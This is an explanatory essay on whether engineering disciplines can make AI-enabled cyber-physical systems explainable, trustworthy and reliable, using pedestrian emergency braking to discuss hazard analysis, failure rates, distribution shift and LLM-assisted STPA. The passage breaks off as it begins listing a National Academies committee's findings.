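# Can engineering disciplines deliver explainable, trustworthy and reliable AI in cyber-physical systems?

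## What have engineers promised, and what would count as keeping the promise?

A cyber-physical system is a machine or network in which software senses and acts on the physical world, such as a car, an aircraft or a power grid. Programmers used to write the rules in these systems by hand, but many systems now also contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data. AI engineering is a proposed discipline that applies engineering methods to AI and AI to engineering. Its supporters believe that electrical, control, systems and reliability engineering, which made airliners dependable, can do the same for machines with learned components. In May 2024, a group of American engineering researchers expressed this belief by promising "explainable, trustworthy, and reliable AI-enabled cyber-physical systems", but they did not say how to tell whether the promise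 had been kept.

### A car that brakes for pedestrians

In a car that brakes by itself when a pedestrian steps into its path, a camera sends images to a neural network, the learned component, which marks where people are in each one. A planner, which in this example is ordinary hand-written software, uses those positions and the car's speed to work out whether a collision is coming and how hard to brake. The brakes then slow the car, and the next image shows the street from a slightly different place. The car differs from a program that labels photographs because its sensing, deciding and acting form a closed loop, so each error changes the situation in which it makes its next decision.

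The loop has little time to respond. At 45 mph (72 km/h) a car covers about 20 metres a second and needs about 25 metres to stop under firm braking on a dry road (8 metres per second squared). If the network first marks a pedestrian at 30 metres, the planner has roughly a quarter of a second to start braking if the car is to stop in time. A network that marks the pedestrian in one image and loses them in the next few can use up that time.

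In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, a system of this kind that they released as open-source software and ran in a driving simulator. Its network is from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors, which divide an image into a grid. The network predicts boxes around possible objects for each cell, with a confidence score for every box, and a further step removes redundant boxes. Someone has to choose the score at which a box counts as a pedestrian. Lowering this threshold makes the car less likely to miss people but more likely to brake for shadows. Borg and colleagues found that even the formula for choosing between candidate networks contains similar trade-offs, so the whole project team has to agree on it.

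Both errors occur on real roads. In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a braking standard for new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph, and NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press article on the same delay, reports the opposite error. Lorry drivers complained that the shadow of an overpass could set off their brakes, and NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints of lorries that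 braked with nothing in the road. These reports cover complete braking systems, which may use radar as well as cameras, so they do not show how much of the trouble comes from a neural network.

### How safety engineers reason about harm

Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Two obvious hazards for the braking car are failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking hard for no reason with a lorry close behind. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare reactor meltdown and frequent car crashes can both be serious risks.

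No machine has zero risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that this level varies between contexts and over time. People accept more risk in a military aircraft than in an airliner, and the Wright brothers accepted more than any passenger would today. The fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Engineers who offer their methods to AI can point to that record, and it sets a high standard.

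*Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) sets out the settled order of the work. Engineers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the braking car, this might be city streets, day and night, at up to 45 mph. They then split the domain into scenarios, such as a child running out from behind a parked van at dusk. For each scenario, they search systematically for ways the system could cause harm (a hazard analysis), then estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm.

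The result determines how much care each function needs, which many industries express as a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. Traffic lights might need level 1, while an airliner's electronic flight controls need level 4, which requires more redundancy, harder testing and tighter limits on the design. The car industry has adapted this approach in the standard ISO 26262.

Development then follows the V-model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, breaking the requirements for the whole car into requirements for subsystems and then for single components. At the bottom they build the parts. They then work up the right arm, testing each component, then each subsystem, then the car against the requirements at the same level on the left. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is what people need. The V-model is meant to catch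 errors early, when they cost less to fix. It also assumes that someone can write a testable requirement for every component, which is routine for a brake valve but much harder for a task like "recognise a pedestrian".

### Four properties that can fail separately

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of physical harm. Suppose the braking car checks its camera at every start and stays in the garage when it finds a fault. If this happens one morning in ten, the car is unreliable, but nobody gets hurt.

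A system can also be reliable but unsafe, which is the more treacherous case because high reliability is easy to mistake for safety. Suppose engineers specify a pedestrian as an upright person on foot. The network detects such people almost every time, and no part ever breaks. Then somebody crosses in a wheelchair and the car drives on, even though every component met its specification. The car industry has a separate standard for such hazards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards from a system that works as designed but cannot handle some situations on the road. Borg and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy ISO 26262 and still be hazardous.

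Trustworthiness means deserving trust, as shown by evidence that others can check. It is different from how much people actually trust a system. For example, a carmaker could build a safe and reliable braking system but keep all its test records secret. Its customers might be delighted, but an outsider could not tell the car from a dangerous one with the same advertising.

Explainability is the degree to which someone can tell people, correctly and usefully, why a system behaved as it did. SMIRK lacks explainability, since its networks do not actively explain their outputs, but Borg and colleagues argue from 34 items of evidence that its learned component is safe enough for a very narrow simulated setting.

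Explainability, trustworthiness and reliability overlap somewhat. Proof that a car is unsafe is also a reason not to trust it, and an assessor who cannot learn why a network fails will find the rest of the evidence harder to judge.

### Where the promise comes from

The Engineering Research Visioning Alliance (ERVA), which the US National Science Foundation funds to identify directions for engineering research, made the promise in *AI Engineering* (2024). The report says that engineering disciplines "will bring their domain knowledge, techniques, tools, and culture" to new AI systems. It grew out of proposals by 28 participants from universities, companies and government, whom ERVA brought together on 7 and 8 November 2023.

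The participants intended engineering to improve AI and AI to improve engineered systems. Their model is the computer chip, since AI runs on chips and chip designers already use AI to design the next ones. The promise about cyber-physical systems concerns the first goal, using engineering to improve AI.

The participants argued that engineers should lead because they specialise in taking a technology from basic concept to deployment, and because their professional code requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". They added that AI already has links with signal processing, information theory and control theory. ERVA's press release, *New Report* (2024), also cited a poll in which the American public was more concerned than excited about AI. The professional code is a weaker argument than the technical links, because it comes from the National Society of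 Professional Engineers and a good deal of AI development happens outside any such society. The technical links are a better argument because researchers can check method by method whether a technique carries over to learned components.

The report contains twelve "grand challenges" in three groups: design, manufacturing and operations; humans and society; and national initiatives. Under safe AI, the participants called for ways to test systems that keep learning after release, research on how often to retest them, better management of training data, and common standards. For rare events, they wanted physics-based models alongside data-driven ones, and sampling methods that make efficient use of simulations and scarce field data. They also proposed research on teams of people and AI, foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) with physical laws and uncertainty built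 in, and an institute for autonomous systems. Explainability comes first in the promise but is in none of the twelve headings. It appears as "intelligibility" in a discussion of ethics and as "interpretability" in a list of desirable features.

In complex systems such as commercial aircraft, months or years can pass between the discovery of a safety risk and the repair of its cause. The participants wrote that AI could shorten this greatly, but that how to certify the resulting updates "remains an unanswered problem". Certification is formal acceptance by an authority that a product meets its safety rules, so the unsolved part is convincing somebody outside the engineering profession. The participant list shows no affiliation with a road-safety or aviation regulator. The participants also conceded that current AI methods perform poorly where data are scarce or absent, which is where serious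 accidents mostly occur.

The document is a research agenda, and its recommendations do not represent the views of the National Science Foundation. It reports no experiment and does not compare systems built with and without engineering methods, so it provides almost no evidence that engineering will deliver explainable, trustworthy and reliable AI. It is useful as a record of what engineers believe they have to offer.

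### Other programmes under the same name

The term predates ERVA's use of it. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, was using it in 2019, when Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya's *AI Engineering* made eleven recommendations to decision makers, chiefly those in the US Department of Defense. They viewed an AI system as a software-intensive system, so established software practice applies, with extra care for data and uncertainty. Their first recommendation includes checking that no simpler solution would do. The SEI founded an AI division in 2021. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021) gives the division's three aims as AI that is scalable, robust and secure, and human-centred, and does not list physical safety as a separate aim.

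Germany's "KI-Engineering" (KI stands for *künstliche Intelligenz*, artificial intelligence) is more closely tied to machinery. A centre for it opened in Karlsruhe in August 2020 with money from the state of Baden-Württemberg. Its founders complained that industrial AI projects produced good prototypes that never went into long-term use. Pfrommer, Usländer and Beyerer (2022), in *KI-Engineering*, attribute this partly to a missing view of the whole system and look for a remedy in the history of older disciplines. Electrical engineering rests on the theory that Maxwell set out in 1873. Software engineering arose after many large projects failed in the 1960s, and systems engineering grew up around efforts such as the Apollo missions. From these cases they derive six marks of an established discipline: systematic theory, shared tools, settled processes, standards and legal requirements, training,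 and professional societies. They acknowledge that KI-Engineering did not yet have an established methodological foundation. Beyerer, Pfrommer and Usländer (2022), in *AI Systems Engineering*, also list six open questions, one of which is how an AI-enabled system can pass certification in a regulated industry. This is the same problem, or nearly the same, that ERVA left unanswered two years later.

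Systems and mechanical engineers have since taken similar positions. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report v2.1* (2026) calls for applying the same safety and certification rigour to AI as to other mission-critical equipment. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) treats AI as a component within an engineered system and calls for validation in proportion to the consequences of its use.

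In everyday use, "AI engineering" now more often means building applications on foundation models that a few laboratories train and offer as a service. An AI engineer in this sense might connect a chatbot to a company's documents and never work on a physical system such as a brake. The promise about cyber-physical systems depends on the older sense of the term, which is still in use. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), for example, follows the SEI's usage.

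### What each discipline brings

Control engineers work with feedback, in which a controller observes a system's state in real time and acts to change it. Pfrommer and colleagues trace the idea from the governor on Watt's steam engine to the simple controllers in nearly every household appliance. For the braking car, control theory supplies the equations of motion, from which an engineer can calculate the last moment at which braking still prevents a collision. That calculation makes runtime assurance possible, in which a trusted monitor overrides an untrusted controller before the system leaves its safe states. Electrical engineers contribute the sensors, chips and signal processing, which matter a great deal when a camera has to work in the dark. ERVA's event brief, *Strategic Thinking for Engineering Research in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, credited robotics, automation and control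 theory with leading the development of AI with safety guarantees.

Systems engineering concerns what Simon Ramo called "the design of the whole as distinguished from the design of the parts". Systems engineers keep the requirements for camera, network, planner and brakes consistent, and they look for accidents that can happen without any component failing. An SEI (2026) webcast presents one method for this, System Theoretic Process Analysis, which covers design flaws and unsafe interactions as well as component failures. An unsafe interaction occurs, for example, when a driver who has come to rely on the automatic brake looks down at a phone.

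Reliability engineers work out how each part can fail, how often, and with what effect, then combine the results into the probability that the whole system fails. Their methods suit brake hoses, which wear out in similar ways in every car. But a neural network's errors depend on what is in front of the camera rather than on wear.

Formal methods come from logic and computer science as much as from engineering. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For example, an engineer might prove that the planner always commands full braking once a pedestrian the network has marked is closer than the stopping distance. The proof would not cover a pedestrian the network never marked.

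All of these disciplines contribute to assurance, the work of producing justified confidence that a system meets its requirements. Engineers often present the result as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting.

### Tests of delivery

ERVA's participants left the choice of measures to future research, so the tests have to come from the definitions. Pons and Ozkaya (2019), in *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems*, argue that every quality an engineer claims for a system should have a practical scale of measure, because regulators need one to decide whether the system complies. Engineers also have to decide what to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw four key questions from work on systems such as flight control, and the first is "What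 is the system?" For the braking car, the answer has to include the brakes, the driver and the street, because the network can injure someone only as part of that larger system.

Engineers would also have to show that their methods caused any improvement. If pedestrian detection improves because companies collect more images and train larger networks, that is very little evidence that the engineering disciplines have kept their promise. Better evidence would be a comparison of systems developed with and without a given method, or examples of hazards that the method found or stopped.

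The evidence for reliability is the rate of missed pedestrians per encounter and the rate of false brakings per thousand miles, each with a margin of error and measured within the operational design domain over enough driving to support the figures. The maker's engineers need these numbers first, then fleet operators and insurers. The number of installed systems is no substitute for these rates. Twenty carmakers had fitted automatic braking to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles by the end of 2023, according to the Reuters story *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, published by Boursorama, but NHTSA was still uncertain in late 2026 whether the fleet could meet its standard on time.

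To show that a car is safe, its maker has to identify the hazards, the safeguard against each and the risk that remains, and somebody other than the maker has to set the tolerable level of risk. Injury records from the road should then agree with the maker's estimate of the remaining risk. This evidence is for the regulator, who acts on behalf of pedestrians who did not choose the car. Passing a fixed set of braking tests is only partial evidence, because the tests cover few of the situations that occur on a street. The estimate should also include both the risk of failing to brake for a pedestrian and the risk of braking needlessly, which may injure people behind the car.

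Trustworthiness depends on what outsiders conclude when they have the evidence and are free to publish a bad result. Assessors, courts and accident investigators are the natural audience for that evidence. Borg and colleagues gave outsiders much of what they need by publishing both SMIRK and its safety case, though only for a simulated car in a minimal domain. A survey of drivers' confidence would not establish trustworthiness, since people can trust a car that does not deserve it.

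Explainability depends first on the audience. An engineer repairing a missed detection needs a different explanation from a crash investigator or a driver whose car has suddenly stopped in traffic. Every explanation must be correct. If the explanation is that the network reacted to a shadow, removing the shadow from the image should change the output. The explanation must also be useful, which an experiment can test by checking whether people who receive it find the defect sooner, or take over the wheel sooner, than people who do not.

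## Why do established safety methods struggle with components that learn from data?

Safety engineers normally check a braking system by recording what each part must do, linking each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and measuring how much of that code their tests have run. They also work out what happens when a part fails, and repeat the relevant checks after any change. This works when people have designed every part and can explain it, but a neural network learns to recognise pedestrians from data, using a method nobody designed.

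SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), produced by a joint committee with its European counterpart EUROCAE and numbered AIR6988 and ER-022, compares the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems with the usual way of developing machine learning. A later set of slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarizes the gap in three contrasts, which apply equally to the braking car. First, conventional engineers start from knowledge, such as requirements and models, while machine-learning developers start from data. Second, engineers can read each other's conventional designs, but people cannot directly understand the design of a complex network. Third, conventional source code can be traced back to the functions somebody asked for, whereas a network's low-level design comes out of training and has no direct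 link to those functions.

### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

Written requirements work well for most of the car. An engineer can require the brakes to reach a certain deceleration within a fifth of a second and then test them with a stopwatch. Requirements work just as well for the planner, because the equations of motion give the right answer for any speed and distance.

The requirement "detect every pedestrian" is hard to specify because the network's input is an image, and nobody can define in terms of pixel values which images contain a pedestrian. This is also why the car needs a network. A definition in words doesn't solve the problem either, because engineers would have to keep adding cases, such as wheelchair users, a child in a dinosaur costume, a man carrying a mattress, and a woman lying in the road. They would also have to exclude a life-size picture of a person on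 a bus-stop poster.

Rueß and Burton (2022) also use emergency braking as their example in *Safe AI*. They call such a setting an open context because nobody can describe it fully enough to define the right behaviour in every situation. The result is a semantic gap between what people intend the system to do and what they have specified. They separate the difficulty of the task from the difficulties of a particular technique. A street would be an open context for a hand-written detector too, so machine learning does not cause all of the difficulty.

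Training data act as a partial specification. Each labelled image specifies where the network should draw a box in that picture, but even a million of them leave open what it should do with every other picture. Rueß and Burton consider dividing the operating conditions by *n* yes-or-no features into 2ⁿ cells and sampling images from each. Just 30 features, such as wet road, low sun or partly hidden person, produce more than a billion cells.

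Training does not guarantee the right output even on the training images, since it reduces the overall error but rarely brings it to zero. The National Academies add that it is hard to define what a dataset covers. An image consists of so many numbers that every image is far from every other, and many teams train on data collected for another purpose.

Engineers can still write useful, testable requirements for a network that learns from data. They can require its output to stay the same when an image changes by less than a stated amount. They can also derive requirements from the rest of the car. If the planner can tolerate an error of one metre in a pedestrian's position, the network must locate pedestrians to within one metre. However, neither kind of requirement defines which images contain a pedestrian.

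### Tracing and test coverage

Tracing lets engineers find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. They can trace the rule "brake fully when the distance is below the stopping distance" to a few lines of the planner's code. But the network's code is a general routine for multiplying and adding numbers, which could be used just as well to detect other objects. The network detects pedestrians because of its weights, the millions of numbers adjusted during training, and no particular weight corresponds to "wheelchair".

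Engineers can trace a requirement to data instead. If the car must detect wheelchair users at dusk, they can look up the training and test images for that case and may find none. This check takes little effort and is worthwhile, but having many such images does not prove that the network learned from them.

Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements and decisions that the tests have run. In ordinary software, a branch the tests haven't run may hide a serious bug, so aviation engineers require more thorough coverage for more critical code. In a typical detection network, nearly every line runs for every image. One photograph of an empty road can therefore give complete statement coverage, even if no test image contains a pedestrian.

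Counting decisions is not much better. The main decision in many networks is a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, which each unit performs separately. A network with *n* such units has up to 2ⁿ patterns of zero and non-zero outputs. With 300 units, this limit exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, and practical networks have far more units. Coverage is still useful for the hand-written code around the network, such as code that resizes images or removes duplicate boxes.

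### Failure analysis and the missing failure rate

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every part, the ways it can fail, and what each failure does to the system. For example, a brake hose can leak or burst, and workshop records show how often this happens. A second hydraulic circuit helps because two hoses rarely burst together. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the method suits hardware parts with known failure rates but misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole. For a neural network that detects pedestrians, an engineer could add the row "network misses pedestrian; car does not brake", but would have little information about the cause or rate of that failure.

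Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains why the rate is a problem. A network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so it fails systematically, as faulty software does. Aviation engineers do not normally give software a failure rate. They demand a more rigorous development process when a failure would be more serious, and aim to remove the errors. But no known process removes all the errors from a large vision network, so Pai gives it a failure probability after all, with the randomness coming from the surroundings:

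P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here *x* is an input, P(x) is the probability that it occurs in use, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network's output is wrong and 0 if it is right. Pai applies this to a system that warns pilots about no-entry signs at airports, and derives a target of at most 2 failures in 10,000 flights for the learned component.

The definition is sensible, but the failure rate it gives depends on where the network is used as well as on the network itself. Suppose a network misses every pedestrian who wears reflective strips and detects everyone else. If one pedestrian in a thousand wears them, its failure rate is 0.1 per cent. At roadworks, where nearly everyone wears them, the same network fails almost every time.

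Safety methods also run into trouble when they assume that a learned component's errors are independent. The National Academies note that 5 per cent error is excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, while critical subsystems are expected to have failure rates below one in a billion, though the units differ. A car gets many images of the same pedestrian, but consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so a network that misses someone in one will often miss them in the next. The chance of missing twelve in a row is therefore much higher than the roughly two in 10¹⁶ that a 5 per cent error rate would give if errors were independent.

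Under ISO 26262, engineers can meet a strict safety requirement with redundant subsystems that each meet a weaker one, but *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) stresses that the subsystems must be independent and diverse. A second copy of a neural network would make the same mistakes as the first, and even different networks from two suppliers may not be independent and diverse enough if they were trained on similar images.

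### Change control

When a carmaker changes the material of a brake hose, its engineers work out which requirements and tests the change affects, and repeat those tests. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the software equivalent, in which fixed interfaces between parts let engineers assure and update one part without assuring the whole system again, provided that the part meets its specification. That condition is hard to meet for a pedestrian detector, because it has no complete specification.

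Suppose the car misses wheelchair users, and the developers add 5,000 pictures of them and retrain the network. Retraining may change every weight. The new network may detect wheelchair users better but miss some cyclists that the old one found, and engineers cannot work out in advance which results will change. The network still outputs boxes and scores, but engineers may have tuned the planner to the old network's errors. It is sensible to treat the retrained network as a new part, rerun all its tests, and record the data, code and weights behind each version. This is feasible, but it loses much of the saving in work that change control was supposed to provide.

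### A hazard analysis of the whole car

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works better for components that learn from data. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), it assumes that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems come from unsafe interactions and inadequate control among parts that work as designed. The analyst therefore treats safety as a control problem. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies the method to a neural-network controller and includes human decisions and management among the possible causes.

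The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes people want to avoid. For the braking car, these are injury and damage to vehicles. Two hazards could lead to these losses. The car could get closer to a pedestrian than its stopping distance (H1), or it could brake sharply for no reason with a vehicle close behind (H2).

The next step is to draw the control structure. The planner commands the brakes, and the camera and network give it feedback about the street. The driver can also brake, and gets feedback from the windscreen and dashboard. The analyst then takes each command in turn and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the planner's command to brake, the results might look like this:

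| How the command is unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car does not brake for a wheelchair user (H1) | The developers collected images only of people on foot |
| Given when it should not be | The car brakes under a bridge with a lorry behind (H2) | The network marks a shadow as a person |
| Too early or too late | Braking starts 20 metres from the pedestrian when the car needs 25 (H1) | The planner waits for several detections in a row |
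| Too long or too short | The car releases its brakes while still moving towards the pedestrian (H1) | The car's nose dips, the camera tilts, and the network loses the person |

In the last row, nothing has broken. The camera works, the network has made one of its expected errors, and the planner has followed its program, which is to stop braking when there is no box, so an FMEA could easily miss this accident. Engineers could fix the problem without a better network by having the planner keep a pedestrian in memory for a second after the last detection. That would cause some needless braking, so the analyst would have to go back to H2.

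The late-braking row is also about design. At 45 mph, a car whose network first marks the pedestrian at 30 metres has about a quarter of a second to spare. Waiting for five more images at 20 images a second uses all of that time.

STPA still works with learned components because the analyst only has to assume that the network's output can be wrong. For the same reason, it reveals little about when the output will be wrong. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with such components. In every paper, the smallest unit of analysis was a whole component, and only two covered development as well as operation.

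Qi and colleagues therefore proposed DeepSTPA, which extends the analysis to the data, the training and the layers of the network. They tried it on an emergency brake whose network learned by trial and error from numerical rewards. The new unsafe actions it identified included a developer leaving something out of the reward formula and a layer discarding too much of its input.

The extension into development is convincing because people choose the data and rewards, and an analyst can examine those choices like any other control action. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) similarly treats data scientists' changes to a model as control actions. The extension into layers is less convincing because engineers can rarely trace a particular missed pedestrian to one layer's settings. Qi and colleagues rated their own method "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA "partial", but did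 not show that the extra findings would have prevented accidents.

### Can language models do the analysis?

STPA is laborious. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o the control diagram, losses and hazards of an example from the standard STPA handbook, and had it generate 50 unsafe control actions at a time for an engineer to review. They report high accuracy, but in an earlier trial cited in Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026), about half of the unsafe control actions GPT-4 generated needed expert correction.

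The handbook example may overstate the model's ability, since it is public and well known. Counting correct answers also leaves out the hazards the model missed, which matter more than a few useless suggestions. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) measured both kinds of error. As the researchers queried the models repeatedly, the share of unsafe control actions found levelled off at around 92 per cent, while the share of the models' answers that were correct fell.

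For a larger trial, reported in *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 industry records in which certified engineers had analysed a car that accelerates without a command. They tested nine language models on 1,000 of these cases. The models had to describe the hazard and then rate its severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid harm. Under ISO 26262, these ratings determine whether the hazard needs a special safety level and, if so, which one from A to D.

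The models were good at naming who was at risk, but their accounts of how the accident would happen scored at most 0.20 out of 1 against the engineers' versions. These accounts often left out a slope, a slippery road or the distance to the next car. For the safety level, Wu and colleagues used a score that weights rare and common levels equally, where 1 is perfect. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261. A simple set of hand-written rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

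Asking the models to write out their reasoning increased the share of hazardous cases they placed in the category with no safety level, the most dangerous error, from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. The models also overstated some risks. In one case, a road user was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car already slowing down from 40 km/h. The engineers rated harm as easy to avoid and chose level B, but a model rated it as hard to avoid and chose level D. The benchmark covers only one kind of malfunction, and newer models may do better, but these results rule out leaving the ratings to the tested models.

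Ordinary software can fix some of the weaknesses. Tetteh and colleagues list familiar faults of such tools, including invented safety standards, constraints too vague to test, and no record of which prompt produced which result. In their tool, a program creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the language model must fill in each entry or justify leaving it out. This prevents skipped combinations without explanation, but the model can still fill in an entry badly or omit a controller from the diagram the program uses to create the entries.

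Siddique worries that an engineer who starts from a model's draft may spend the day correcting it and never look for hazards it omits. Siddique recommends that engineers either work independently of the model and merge the results afterwards, or finish their own analysis before asking the model to find gaps. The argument is theoretical and draws on older research into over-reliance on automation, so a controlled trial with safety engineers would be valuable. In the meantime, doing the human analysis first adds little work and seems wise.

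### How learned components fail

Engineers can use hazard analysis to establish that failing to detect a pedestrian is dangerous. To find out which pedestrians a neural network will miss, they also need to know how learned components fail.

One common cause is distribution shift, which means that the images in use differ from those in training. A network trained on Californian streets may encounter a snowstorm, or a new kind of scooter may become popular after the car goes on sale. The car's error rate then changes even though no part has worn out. The National Academies note that current methods also have difficulty recognising when an input lies outside the training data, so the car may not detect the change.

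Rare cases can cause failures even when conditions stay the same. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a white lorry against a bright sky. The lorry's height and angle also contributed. Each factor is ordinary, but the combination is rare, and engineers cannot collect images of every combination.

A network can also learn a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not part of it. If most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, the stripes may raise the network's confidence that a person is present. Test images from the same streets will contain the same pattern, so the network can score well on them and still miss someone crossing elsewhere. Spurious cues are therefore hard to find with the usual practice of setting aside part of the data for testing.

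Tests of real cars show that automatic emergency braking can perform unevenly. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 models by driving them at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark, varying the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent and the Subaru Forester in 2 per cent. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its moving limbs, which help human drivers to recognise a person, the Honda and Mazda did not slow down at all. The Subaru's only collision also happened with the strips, though the car had slowed by more than 80 per cent, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025).

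This looks like a failure of a learned component, but the cause is unknown. Kidd and Spivey suggest that either the hardware was insufficient or the detection algorithms were too brittle. The Subaru's result shows that equipment already on sale could do the task. The finding is also consistent with wider crash data. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads, although most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

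Deliberate attacks are a further problem. The National Academies show a photograph of a school bus that a network classifies as an ostrich after a change too small for people to notice. This is possible because a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers, and a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the output. An attacker can also put a pattern on a physical object, such as a road sign. This is usually harder than changing a digital file, because the pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in different light.

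Attacks are a particular problem for safety arguments based on failure rates. In Pai's formula, an error-causing input adds little to the total if it almost never occurs. But an attacker looks for such an input and makes it occur, so a low failure rate in ordinary traffic is weak evidence of safety against someone trying to cause a crash.

### When one model drives the whole car

The braking car described so far has a boundary between its network and its planner, where engineers can count the pedestrians the network misses. They can also check the planner separately. In end-to-end driving, developers train the whole chain from camera to controls together. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes modular end-to-end systems, which keep separate parts with explicit interfaces but train them jointly, from monolithic ones, in which a single model does everything. Researchers are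 also developing vision-language-action models, which take instructions in words as well, for both robots and cars. These models can likewise remove the boundaries between parts.

A model that goes directly from images to actions can use details that a box around a pedestrian leaves out, such as whether the person is looking at a phone or about to step off the kerb. Engineers don't have to choose these details in advance. When they design an interface by hand, such as the box, they may choose the wrong one.

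A monolithic model is harder to assure because it may have no identifiable output meaning "pedestrian at 30 metres". Engineers therefore cannot easily set a requirement for pedestrian detection, measure its errors, or tell whether a late stop came from poor detection or poor planning. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the driving software has only one row, because there is only one component to analyse. Retraining the model to improve motorway merging may also change how the car brakes for children, so any update may require the whole system to be reassessed.

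When a component learns from data, the losses, the hazards and the four ways in which braking can be unsafe stay the same in STPA, because they concern the car and the street. But most of the causes now lie inside a single learned component. Kou and colleagues tried to analyse these causes for a motorway driving system, tracing hazards through data collection, training, testing and use, and between the model's perception, navigation and planning parts. They could do this because they studied the modular version, which still has such parts. In their worked example, they identified hazards and designed safeguards, but did not run a road trial to test whether the safeguards help.

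Another option is to divide the assurance work by the causes of defects instead of by the car's components. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, does this for end-to-end driving with a scheme from factory quality control, which sorts causes into people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. Engineers can then examine who labelled the data and how the testers measured errors, even when the model has no parts to inspect. But a well-run process can still produce a network that fails to detect wheelchairs, so the safety case for a monolithic model has to rely far more on tests of the complete car.

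## How do engineers and machine-learning researchers differ, and does it matter?

Many failures of a learned component begin with people. One person chooses the training images, another labels them, and whoever retrains the network may not tell the team that wrote the planner. The people who train networks and those responsible for safety often come from different professions. The National Academies call this divide the most important finding of their 2025 report on machine learning in safety-critical systems.

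### The National Academies' diagnosis

The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the study. The National Academies asked a committee which measures of trustworthiness carry over from older systems to learned components, how to test a model whose workings nobody can inspect, and what research would help. The committee could publish findings but not recommendations. George Pappas, an engineering professor at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the committee, and its members included the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich. Nine of the eleven members came from universities (one of the nine resigned in July 2024), and the other two came from IBM and Microsoft. None came from a carmaker, an aircraft manufacturer or a safety regulator, though the committee consulted industry researchers and safety professionals.

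The committee considered only physical harm, in systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. It left out chatbots. It also left out cybersecurity and the role of people, including the decisions of developers and operators, because each needed a study of its own. Leaving out the role of people is awkward because the committee's main finding is about how two groups of people work.

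The report describes what was known at the end of 2024, so its account of what models can do is now two years old. Some of that account is older still, such as the figure for the best image-recognition accuracy, which comes from a 2019 paper. Professional habits change more slowly than models, so the main finding has probably aged better.

The committee reached five findings:

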